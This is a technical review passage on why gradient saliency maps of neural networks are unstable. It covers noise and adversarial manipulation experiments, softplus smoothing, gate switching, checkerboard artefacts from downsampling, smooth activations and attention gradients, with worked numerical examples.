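The noise in this experiment is large. Independent noise of 10% of the range at every point would be visible as grain, and at 100% it would obscure most of the wind field. The forecast may have stayed stable because the noise affected only one of the 21 quantities, and perhaps one that matters little for the next hour's rain. The results therefore apply to the heavy noise that smoothing methods deliberately add (Essafouri and colleagues use 20% for these), not to two nearly identical inputs.

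The saliency map's centre may also have moved because noise spread some of the map's weight evenly over the grid, without shifting any feature. Paris lies about 260 km north of the middle of the grid. If the original map were centred on Paris, spreading only 4% to 6% of its weight this way would move the centre by 10 to 15 km.

Essafouri and colleagues computed the optimal transport plan between the maps to show that the features themselves move. This plan turns one map into the other by shifting weight across the grid with the least total movement. In the plan, weight moved from the original features to nearby points. But a transport plan describes every difference between two maps as movement, even when only the brightness of pixels has changed. If one pixel fades from $0.5$ to $0.4$ and its neighbour brightens from $0.5$ to $0.6$, the plan moves $0.1$ from one to the other. Minimising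 total movement also favours short moves. The jumps of the peak are better evidence that the map's emphasis changes, although a small change can also make the peak jump between two distant points of almost equal height.

The experiment also cannot show which gates were responsible, because it did not record any. Essafouri and colleagues attribute the displacement in convolutional networks partly to max pooling, but their own model mixes convolution with attention and reduces its resolution with strided convolutions. Unlike max pooling, strided convolutions skip positions at fixed intervals, so noise cannot change which positions they skip. The team concludes that averaging noisy maps point by point blurs them, and combines the maps by optimal transport instead.

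### Perturbations chosen to change the map

Random noise pushes a unit's pre-activation up at some pixels and down at others, and most of this cancels. A deliberate perturbation can avoid the cancellation. If every pixel changes by $\pm\varepsilon$ at random, the pre-activation of a first-layer unit with weights $w$ typically changes by

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

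If each sign matches the sign of the weight, the change is

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1 = \varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i| .$$

With $n$ weights of equal size, the second number is $\sqrt n$ times the first. This factor is about 5 for a $3 \times 3$ filter on three colour channels, and nearly 400 for a unit that takes a whole $224 \times 224$ colour image as input. With the same limit on the change to each pixel, a perturbation can therefore reach much more distant gate boundaries.

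Ghorbani and colleagues use this argument for a single smooth unit to explain why high-dimensional inputs make maps fragile. This explanation fits their finding that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than larger ImageNet images.

The attacks change the image in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the old and new maps. They keep only images with the same predicted class. One attack lowers the importance of the original top pixels, another moves the map's centre as far as possible, and a third draws importance to a region the attacker chooses.

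An attacker cannot use the derivative of a ReLU network's saliency map to guide the search, because the map is constant within each region and its derivative there is zero. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, then tested the finished image on the original network.

Within the same limit of 8 per pixel, the attacks reduced both rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap far more than random noise did. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The top-pixel and centre attacks affected these two measures similarly, but the centre attack produced the most visible changes. Of the measures, centre displacement best matched what people saw. In one example, a network still classified an image correctly as a trailer truck, but the saliency map highlighted a cloud above the truck.

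A perturbation can change the saliency map without changing the score, because the map and the score can be sensitive to different input directions. Using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the score fastest.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map copy a target. They took two photographs, computed the map of one, and altered the other until its map matched. The search minimises

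$$\lVert h(x') - h_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the map, $g$ is the network's full list of outputs, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to penalise a change in the outputs. In one case, a photograph of a dog acquired the map of a cat. In another, the map displayed the text "this explanation was manipulated".

They ran 100 such attacks for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. For the plain gradient, each attack took 1,500 steps. The new maps closely resembled their targets, the images looked almost unchanged, and the predicted class never changed. The median change in the list of class probabilities was about $0.001$. Layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation hold up well against random noise but were just as easy to manipulate, so good results with random noise do not guarantee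 a stable map. The attacks on the gradient worked about equally well on three other networks, including the residual network ResNet-18.

Both sets of experiments are several years old and concern image classifiers small by current standards. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, repeated the top-pixel attack on integrated gradients. They changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The top-1,000 overlap fell to 47%, not far above the 33% expected by chance, and Kendall's rank correlation fell to 0.17. Sarpong and Commey call such manipulation "well documented" in their 2026 survey, but their literature search ended in April 2025.

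### Curvature and softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their results by geometry. All inputs with the same output as a given image form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, and the gradient turns only as fast as the surface bends. Write $n(x)$ for the gradient scaled to length one and $\lambda_{\max}$ for the strongest curvature nearby. Then, for two points on the surface at a distance $d$ along it,

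$$\lVert n(x) - n(x')\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d .$$

In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where a gate switches. In the worked network, the line of constant output through $(1,\ 0.95)$ is perpendicular to $(8, -6)$ until it reaches the boundary $x_1 = x_2$. There it turns by about $82°$ and continues perpendicular to $(1, 1)$. The curvature at such a kink is infinite, so the inequality sets no limit.

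Softplus rounds off the kinks. It and its gate are

$$\frac1\beta \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}} .$$

The gate rises gradually from $0$ to $1$, over a range of $z$ that widens as $\beta$ gets smaller. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the curvature in a softplus network is at most $\beta C$, where $C$ depends on the weights and on how small the gradient can become. The bound covers the gradient's direction, which determines the relative importance of the pixels, but not its length.

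They therefore propose to leave the network alone and to replace its ReLUs by softplus only when computing the map, with $\beta$ around $1$. In the worked network at $\beta = 1$, the gate of $a_2$ is $0.51$ at $(1,\ 0.95)$ and $0.49$ at $(0.95,\ 1)$, where the ReLU gate drops from $1$ to $0$. The two maps become

| Input | ReLU map | Softplus map |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0.95)$ | $(8, -6)$ | $(4.28, -2.43)$ |
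| $(0.95,\ 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(4.10, -2.23)$ |

With softplus, the distance between the two maps shrinks from $9.9$ to $0.27$. Both softplus maps are close to $(4.5, -2.5)$, the average of the two ReLU maps, because for a single unit the softplus gate is exactly the average of the ReLU gate over a bell-shaped distribution of noise. But the softplus map is the gradient of a different function from the original network. At $(1,\ 0.95)$ the softplus network outputs $9.29$, while the original outputs $4.30$.

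Lowering $\beta$ restored the original maps of the manipulated photographs, both for the gradient and for the other methods. Because an attacker who knows about the defence can target the softplus map directly, the team also ran 100 such attacks. The maps changed much less than without smoothing, although the defence did not block every attack. The changes to the images were about as visible as before or slightly more so. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs a backward pass for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, while softplus needs only one.

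### Counting gate switches

The sum over paths implies that a ReLU network's saliency map changes only when gates switch, and that the size of the change depends on which gates switch. None of these experiments tests this directly, because none counts the gates that switch.

In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound that includes the number of switches. If the input moves along a path of constant output and crosses $K$ kinks, then

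$$\lVert M(x) - M(x')\rVert^2 \le K P^2 ,$$

where $P$ multiplies together one number per weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The bound has little force, however. Since no gate exceeds $1$, $P$ also limits the length of any single map, so two maps can never differ by more than $2P$. Once the input has crossed more than four kinks, the theorem allows a larger change than this simple limit does.

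Wang and Kong come closer to a count. They define the activation consistency of two inputs as

$$\frac{P(\text{on at both})}{\sqrt{P(\text{on at } x)\; P(\text{on at } x')}} .$$

If the same number of units are on at each input, this is the fraction of those units that stay on. In a network with one hidden layer, it is also the fraction of active paths that the two inputs share, and it gives the gradient correlation in the theory of shattered gradients. Wang and Kong show that, for such a network with random weights, it approximates the cosine similarity of the two inputs' integrated-gradients maps.

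They then measured consistency in networks trained against attacks, with and without an extra penalty for changes in the attributions. The penalty raised consistency on all three data sets, and the training method that most improved the stability of attributions also most improved consistency. But the relation was loose, and in one pair of networks for handwritten digits, consistency rose from 0.40 to 0.43 while Kendall's rank correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.16. The comparison covers only a few trained networks, and the penalty could have affected consistency and stability separately.

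No published experiment seems to count the gates that switch for each image and relate that count to the change in its saliency map. Collecting the data would take little compute, because a forward pass already determines every gate. But the count alone would probably predict the change poorly, because some switches change the gradient much more than others. A proper test would weight each switch by the size of the gradient jump it causes.

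## Is the instability in the map or in the network?

Counting every gate switch would not settle whether the map or the network is at fault when two nearly identical images have different saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the map correctly measures sensitivity to infinitesimal changes at both inputs, so the maps differ because the network is fragile. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split separates a feature value of 2.99 from one of 3.01. The two inputs go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, so their correct explanations should also differ.

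The case against the map is that it doesn't show what its users want to know. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who examines the part of a pathology image that the map highlights, perhaps to decide where to take a biopsy. The map would be of little help if it highlighted a different region in a visually indistinguishable image with the same diagnosis. The clinician cares about visible structures, but the derivative describes the network exactly only up to the nearest boundary where a gate switches. In the digit network, that boundary is probably less than one grey level away in an ordinary image file, and a visible change crosses a great many boundaries. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls a gradient completely faithful only where the model has no curvature.

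Both sides accept that the derivative is exact but disagree about whether it is useful. That depends on why the derivative changes so quickly and whether those changes matter for the output. Most experiments on the causes of these rapid changes study grainy maps, in which neighbouring pixels have very different values. Graininess is a separate fault from instability, because a linear network has the same map for every input, however grainy that map is.

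### Training with a smoother activation function

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, suspected that the sharp bend in ReLU makes maps grainy. To measure graininess, they write a map as a sum of waves across the image and compute the average frequency of those waves, the expected frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega ,$$

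where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$. Broad patches give a low value, and pixels that alternate between high and low give a high one. Before this step, they replace the map's values by their ranks, so the result does not depend on the size of the gradient.

They then replaced ReLU, the suspected cause, with its average over Gaussian noise in the pre-activation, which they approximated by softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues had switched to softplus only to compute the map, but Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks with it from the start, so the plain gradient is the exact derivative of the network that makes the predictions. Their main setting, $\beta = 0.9$, is a strong intervention because it amounts to averaging each ReLU over noise with a standard deviation of about $2$ in its pre-activation.

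The networks were small convolutional ones with three to five layers, trained on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Within each data set, only the activation function varied. With ten random starts per data set, smoother activations gave a lower expected frequency on average in every case. The results for Imagenette, in the paper's units, were:

| Method | EF, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | EF, softplus | Gap, softplus |
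|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The smoother activation nearly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient. Because the team changed the activation function directly, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across existing networks would be. The experiment shows that using ReLU makes maps grainier, but the effect can't be attributed to gate switches alone, because training adapts the weights to the activation function and so the path weights changed too. The team also did not compare the maps of an image and a noisy copy, so the step from graininess to instability remains untested.

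The networks were also weak classifiers, because the team stopped training on Imagenette at 60% accuracy so that all the networks would be equally accurate. When they let training run for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy, and the link between smoothness and expected frequency became less clear. Some of the fine detail that smoothing removes may therefore help classification. Among other design choices, batch normalisation made maps much grainier, skip connections made them slightly grainier, and depth had little effect. Shattered-gradient theory predicts that skip connections help and depth hurts, but it concerns how similar gradients are at different inputs, so these results need not contradict it.

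The "gap" in the table is meant to measure how far an explanation departs from the network it explains. Many attribution methods in effect take the gradient of a smoother surrogate $\tilde f$ instead of the network $f$. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as

$$\mathcal G(f, \tilde f) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\rVert^2\, dx .$$

The surrogate is usually only implicit, so the team uses the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the explanation as a stand-in. This difference is large for SmoothGrad in the ReLU network because SmoothGrad removes so much fine detail. The softplus network has little fine detail to remove. The team concludes that changing the network makes the maps smooth without making them less faithful.

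This gap cannot show whether the instability is in the map or the network, because the plain gradient is its standard of truth. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even if it is useless for the changes a clinician cares about. The stand-in also fails to detect when a map's values move to different pixels. In the earlier max-pooling example, the map changed from $(2, -1, 0)$ to $(0, 2, -1)$. Both maps have the same frequencies, so the difference in expected frequency is zero even though the most important pixel has changed.

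### Features that the task does not need

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that many attribution methods were built on untested explanations of the noise. They proposed that the maps are noisy because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If such a feature produces positive pre-activations, it passes through the ReLUs, and the gradient at its pixels is not zero.

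One experiment trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a $10 \times 10$ patch of random values. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy barely changed. The saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch.

In another experiment, they marked the object and the background in 100 correctly classified images and blocked hidden-layer activations a few at a time. Blocking activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead much more than blocking those on the background. Yet the network seemed to pass on background and object features about equally often, though they judged this by inspecting the feature maps and did not measure the frequencies. They also saw small background gradients in the upper layers grow on the way back to the input.

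The patch experiment doesn't support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps can be "untruthful". The patch is irrelevant to the task, but a nonzero derivative means that the network's score responds to it. An entry in the map is exactly zero only if all the pixel's paths are off or their weights cancel, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce either for every pixel of a patch. So the map correctly shows that the network is still sensitive to a useless patch. It would mislead only someone who took it to show which pixels are informative about the class. Kim and colleagues also caution that irrelevant features may not account for all the noise.

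### What the random start leaves behind

Training starts from random weights, and Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, asked how much of the map depends on them. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, all with validation accuracy between 87% and 89%, and compared their maps for the same image. If $\mu$ is the average map and $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation at each pixel, the signal-to-noise ratio is

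$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert} .$$

The average ratio was $0.59$, and across three architectures and two data sets the average ranged from $0.44$ to $0.59$. A ratio of $0.59$ implies a cosine similarity of about $0.26$ between the maps of two such networks, since the shared part contributes $0.59^2$ of a total of $1 + 0.59^2$. For some images, two networks highlighted almost entirely different areas.

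When all networks began with the same weights and only the remaining randomness of training varied, the ratio rose from $0.69$ to $0.83$, still below $1$, so random starts were not the only source of disagreement. On clothing images, the ratio rose with width and fell with depth, and adding ReLUs or max pooling to a linear network lowered it sharply. But a VGG-19 gave qualitatively the same results with softplus as with ReLU. A smooth activation can therefore make each map less grainy without making different networks agree.

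Averaging the maps of 50 networks raises the ratio about sevenfold, by the usual $\sqrt{n}$ rule. The average shows what the networks have in common, which helps a scientist who wants to learn about tumours from a tumour classifier, but not someone who must check the one network a hospital has installed. Woerl and colleagues write that saliency methods tend to capture information about the model rather than the phenomenon it models.

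In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas gives a general reason for such disagreement. Training constrains a model's outputs, and two models can agree on infinitely many predictions but have very different gradients. For example, adding $0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a function changes its value by at most $0.001$ but its slope by up to $10$. The new slope is correct, but nobody using the predictions would notice the change. This weakens the defence of unstable maps, because a map can accurately describe a property of the network that has almost no effect on its predictions.

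### Checkerboards from downsampling

Some graininess comes from the path weights, without any help from the gates. Many convolutional networks shrink the image with a strided convolution, which moves its filter two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, apply the filter

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

in this way to a $16 \times 16$ image and add up the results. Each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights. In every block of four pixels, three therefore have the derivative $1$ and the fourth has $-1$, which makes a regular pattern across the whole map. With a $3 \times 3$ filter, a pixel away from the edge meets four, two or one of the nine weights, depending on its position, so even the number of paths varies from pixel to pixel.

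This example has no activation function, so the pattern is the same for every image. The pattern makes the map grainy but perfectly stable. In a full network, the gates in later layers determine how strongly each part of the pattern appears.

Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first strided convolution in trained networks with a smoother form of downsampling and trained the new layers to reproduce the old outputs. The total variation of gradient maps, a measure of differences between neighbouring pixels, fell by 31.5% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.17 percentage points. They computed these maps at hidden layers, not at the input, and averaged them over 20 noisy copies. The result is still a practical example of what Srinivas describes, because much of the pattern depended on how the original network implemented a function that the modified network reproduces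 closely.

Max pooling can also produce a checkerboard, but through its gates, which send the whole backward signal to one position in each window. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the fine-grained part of the gradient in a ResNet-50 rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so the architecture itself produces much of this grain. Average pooling reduced the fine-grained part.

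They also tested whether the fine grain helps to predict the output. They removed the high frequencies from the gradient, used the filtered gradient to estimate $f(x+\varepsilon)$, and compared the error with that of the full gradient. The errors were nearly the same, while a gradient of zeros or a shuffled one did clearly worse. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative, but that depends on the direction of the step $\varepsilon$. A fine pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ contributes nothing to the prediction when the step changes two neighbouring pixels equally, because the two terms cancel, but it does contribute when the step raises one pixel and lowers the other. The result is therefore a good reason to discount the grain for broad changes such as lighting, but not for changes in fine texture.

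The filtered maps also did better in tests that add or remove pixels in order of importance, which change the image far more than an infinitesimal step does. Filtering raised the plain saliency map's score from $0.18$ to $0.28$ on a measure that compares the effects of adding and removing pixels. The team chose the filter to maximise this score, though on different images. Filtering also lowered the maps' sensitivity to random noise from $0.67$ to $0.53$. So a less exact derivative was more stable and better predicted the effects of large changes.

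### Do gates carry learned information?

If gates hold what a network has learned, a gate switch could be meaningful, and discarding its effect could discard part of the explanation. Lakshminarayanan and Singh examined the role of gates by freezing them. One network supplied the gates for each image, and a second network learned new weights while using those gates, so the path indicators stayed fixed and only the path weights could change.

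On CIFAR-10, learned gates recovered about 95% of the difference in accuracy between random gates and normal training. Copying the gates later in training also raised accuracy, from 72% after 10 epochs to 79.4% after 60.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiment shows that the learned pattern of gates across images is valuable and that one can relearn the weights around it. Their inference that almost all the information a network learns is in its gates is too strong. Weights trained with random gates already achieve most of the accuracy, reaching 67% where guessing would give 10%. On handwritten digits they reach 96.0%, compared with 98.1% for ordinary training. The gates also come from the weights of the network that supplies them, so the information in the gates is in those weights too.

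It provides little evidence about a single switch caused by faint noise. A pattern of thousands of gates can identify a class even if many individual gates are unreliable. The experiments did not measure how much accuracy falls when gates are flipped at random, at the rate at which small noise flips them. The output does not jump when a gate switches, so whether the switch matters depends on how much further the input moves.

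### Testing the slope at the size that matters

For a particular image, then, one can ask whether the slope predicts the output for a change $\delta$ of the kind and size that the user cares about:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \;\approx\; M(x)\cdot\delta .$$

To test an explanation, a clinician might fade a lesion into the surrounding tissue, and a forecaster might shift a wind field by a typical measurement error. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines infidelity as the average squared difference between the output change an explanation predicts and the actual change, over a chosen set of input changes. It also proves that if an explanation changes much more than the model does near an input, the worst infidelity in that neighbourhood cannot be small.

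In the worked network, the maps at $(1,\ 0.95)$ and $(0.95,\ 1)$ are $(8, -6)$ and $(1, 1)$. If the user cares about changes of $0.01$ in one feature, both maps predict the output exactly. The response to a small change really is different at the two inputs, and the instability belongs to the network. For changes of $0.2$, the predictions often fail:

| Change | Predicted from $(1,\ 0.95)$ | Actual | Predicted from $(0.95,\ 1)$ | Actual |
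|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ up by 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| $x_1$ down by 0.2 | −1.60 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| $x_2$ up by 0.2 | −1.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| $x_2$ down by 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.85 |

Five of the eight predictions are wrong, and one of them has the wrong sign. The top row also illustrates the theorem. Its two predictions differ by $1.40$, but the actual changes differ by only $0.35$, so the predictions cannot both be right.

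The average slope over a range of $0.2$ either side of each coordinate is $(5.4, -3.0)$ at the first input and $(3.6, -1.3)$ at the second. These vectors are $2.5$ apart, compared with $9.9$ for the saliency maps, so most of the instability disappears at this scale. But a single slope for $x_1$ still can't describe the effects of both raising and lowering it. From $(1,\ 0.95)$, raising $x_1$ by $0.2$ adds $1.60$ to the output, while lowering it by $0.2$ subtracts only $0.55$.

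## Do smooth activations and attention have the same problem?

In a ReLU network, the saliency map changes only in jumps, when a gate switches. Most recent large models have few such switches. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes smooth activation functions as the norm in modern architectures. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, also contain attention layers, whose multipliers vary continuously with the input. Smooth activations and attention can both make the map change quickly, though without jumps, and attention adds terms to the gradient that a ReLU network does not have.

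### Gates that fade in and out

Two common smooth activation functions are

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. Each multiplies the pre-activation by a number that rises gradually from $0$ to $1$, whereas ReLU's multiplier jumps. The gate is the derivative of the whole function, so the product rule gives it two terms:

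$$\mathrm{SiLU}'(z) = \sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z).$$

| Pre-activation | ReLU gate | SiLU gate | GELU gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The sum over paths keeps its form, but a SiLU gate can take any value from about $-0.10$ to $1.10$ and a GELU gate any value from about $-0.13$ to $1.13$. A path's contribution therefore changes gradually as the input changes. A path through ten units with gates of $0.5$ contributes about a thousandth of its weight. SiLU's output falls slightly as $z$ rises towards $-1.28$, so its gate is negative there, and a single negative gate reverses the sign of a path's contribution.

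Small noise affects smooth gates less than ReLU gates. Near zero, a SiLU gate changes by about half as much as its pre-activation, so halving the noise halves the change in the map. In a ReLU layer, halving the noise halves the average number of jumps but not their size. If the jumps point in unrelated directions, their combined length grows with the square root of their number, so halving the noise reduces the typical change by only about 30%.

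### Steep gates

Smoothness helps only if the gate changes slowly over the range of pre-activations that the noise covers. Rescaling the weights into and out of a unit by $\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$ makes no difference to a ReLU, but it turns a SiLU unit into

$$\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\lambda z) = z\,\sigma(\lambda z),$$

which approaches a ReLU as $\lambda$ grows. Suppose the unit $a_2$ of the worked network used this function. Its pre-activation before rescaling is $0.05$ at the input $(1,\ 0.95)$ and $-0.05$ at $(0.95,\ 1)$.

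| $\lambda$ | Gate at $(1,\ 0.95)$ | Gate at $(0.95,\ 1)$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.03 | −0.03 | 1.05 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $\lambda = 100$ the smooth gate changes slightly more than the ReLU gate. In general, if the input moves by a small step $\delta$, the change in the gate of unit $j$ alters the map by about

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\; g'(z_j)\,(\nabla z_j \cdot \delta)\;\nabla z_j ,$$

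where $g'$ is the slope of the gate, at most $0.5$ for SiLU and $0.8$ for GELU. The gradient $\nabla z_j$ appears twice, so doubling the weights into a unit roughly quadruples this effect near $z_j = 0$. Satkiewicz and colleagues make a related point: a smooth gate can still suppress a signal almost completely if its transition is sharp compared with the local variation in the input. Whether a smooth network has a stable map therefore depends on its trained weights as well as its activation function.

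### The gradient through an attention layer

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words, and represents each token $i$ by a vector $x_i$. An attention layer lets each token collect information from the others. It computes three vectors per token, the query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, the key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and the value $v_i = x_i W_V$, and then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

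where $d$ is the length of a key. The output $o_i$ is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query of token $i$.

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ acts as a gate on the connection from token $j$ to token $i$, and multiplies every path through it. A ReLU gate depends on the pre-activation of one unit, but an attention gate depends on both tokens and, through the softmax denominator, on every other token that $i$ can attend to. The gates into a token add up to $1$, so one can increase only if others decrease. Max pooling is similar, but its gate is $1$ for the largest input and $0$ for the rest. Most attention layers run several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own gates.

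To find the gradient, apply the product rule to the output:

$$do_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, dv_j + \sum_j v_j\, dA_{ij} .$$

The derivative of the softmax is $dA_{ij} = A_{ij}\big(ds_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}\, ds_{im}\big)$. Substituting this and collecting terms turns the second sum into $\sum_j A_{ij}(v_j - o_i)\, ds_{ij}$, so raising a score pulls the output towards the corresponding value. If $\Delta_i$ is the backward signal that arrives at $o_i$, the derivative with respect to the score is

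$$E_{ij} = A_{ij}\; \Delta_i \cdot (v_j - o_i) .$$

Each score depends on one query and one key. The gradient for token $m$ therefore has three terms, as in the matrix formula that Essafouri and colleagues derive:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i A_{im}\, \Delta_i W_V^\top}_{\text{values}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_j E_{mj}\, k_j W_Q^\top}_{\text{queries}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i E_{im}\, q_i W_K^\top}_{\text{keys}} .$$

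The value term describes what token $m$ sends to the tokens that attend to it. The query term describes how a change in $m$ alters how much $m$ attends to each token, and the key term describes how that change alters the attention $m$ receives.

For a small example, let the tokens be the numbers $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, set all three weight matrices to $1$, and take $f = o_1$. The scores are $1$ and $2$, the attention weights are $0.27$ and $0.73$, and the output is $1.73$.

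| Token | Values | Queries | Keys | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.27 |
| $x_2$ | 0.73 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Attention can be less stable than max pooling near a tie. Max pooling switches between inputs when their values are equal, so its output stays continuous. In attention, the scores set the weights, but the output is a weighted average of the values, and two tokens with equal scores can have very different values. If large queries and keys make the softmax sharp, a tiny change in the input can swing the output from one value to the other, so the gradient spikes at the tie. With two tokens, the gradient's query and key terms are proportional to $A_{i1}A_{i2}\,(v_2 - v_1)$, which is largest when attention is evenly split. These terms also grow with the size of the keys and queries.

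### Does noise reroute attention?

Essafouri and colleagues argue that noise reroutes attention, which moves the bright parts of a saliency map. They call this part of their analysis "diagnostic rather than formal". They are right that changing the attention weights generally changes the map, because the weights multiply the value term. To explain why faint noise should change the weights much, they model the tokens as particles on a sphere that attract one another from layer to layer and gather in clusters. Noise shifts the particles' starting positions, so they may form different clusters with different attention weights. The team adds that attention is not Lipschitz, meaning that no single number limits how fast its output can change across all inputs, and concludes that nearby inputs need not stay close together.

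That conclusion does not follow. The function $x^2$ isn't Lipschitz either, because its slope grows without limit, but it is Lipschitz on any bounded range. Particles on a sphere stay in a bounded space and follow smooth equations, so paths that start close together can separate only at a limited rate. For a given depth and sharpness, faint enough noise therefore leaves the attention weights nearly unchanged. Noise can change the clustering only if the input is close to the border between two clusterings, and the argument doesn't show how many real inputs are. The model also sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity, omits the layers between attention layers, and lets the number of tokens go to infinity.

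The model also doesn't explain why the map should shift to neighbouring places. Its clusters consist of tokens with similar vectors, which may represent distant points on the weather grid, yet the team reports that importance moved mainly to adjacent points. Their forecasts also changed little while the maps moved. If attention did switch sharply, it must have switched between tokens with similar values, or the difference must have had little effect on later layers.

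The displacement measurements can't settle the question, because the team's network combines attention with convolution. One could test the argument by recomputing each noisy copy's map with the attention weights from the original input. Most of the displacement should disappear if rerouting causes it.

### The gradient and the fixed-gate map

Holding the gates constant while differentiating gives the exact gradient of a ReLU network. Doing the same with smooth gates, attention weights and normalisation statistics gives a map that differs from the gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues call it the pullback and argue that it is the better generalisation of a linear model's weights. Leaving biases aside, they write the score as $f(x) = w(x)\cdot x$, where $w(x)$ combines all the weights and multipliers at the current input. The fixed-gate map is $w(x)$ itself, while the gradient also includes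 the way $w$ changes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = w_i(x) + \sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial x_i} .$$

| Layer | What the fixed-gate map holds constant | Same as the gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, convolution, skip connection | nothing | yes |
| Batch normalisation at prediction time | nothing, as its statistics are already constants | yes |
| ReLU, max pooling | the gates | yes, except at kinks and ties |
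| SiLU, GELU | the multipliers $\sigma(z)$ and $\Phi(z)$ | no |
| Layer normalisation | the mean and spread of the token's activations | no |
| Attention | the attention weights | no, it keeps only the value term |

At $z = 2$, for example, a SiLU unit multiplies the signal by $0.88$ in the fixed-gate map and by $1.09$ in the gradient. At $z = -2$, the factors are $0.12$ and $-0.09$.

In the attention example, the fixed-gate map is $(0.27,\ 0.73)$ and the gradient is $(0.27,\ 0.93)$. Multiplying the fixed-gate map by the input gives $0.27 \cdot 1 + 0.73 \cdot 2 = 1.73$, which equals the output, while gradient times input gives $2.12$. The gradient is better at predicting small changes. Raising $x_2$ by $0.01$ raises the output by $0.0093$, but the fixed-gate map predicts $0.0073$. In a ReLU network without biases, the same map gives the output when multiplied by the input and also predicts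 small changes correctly.

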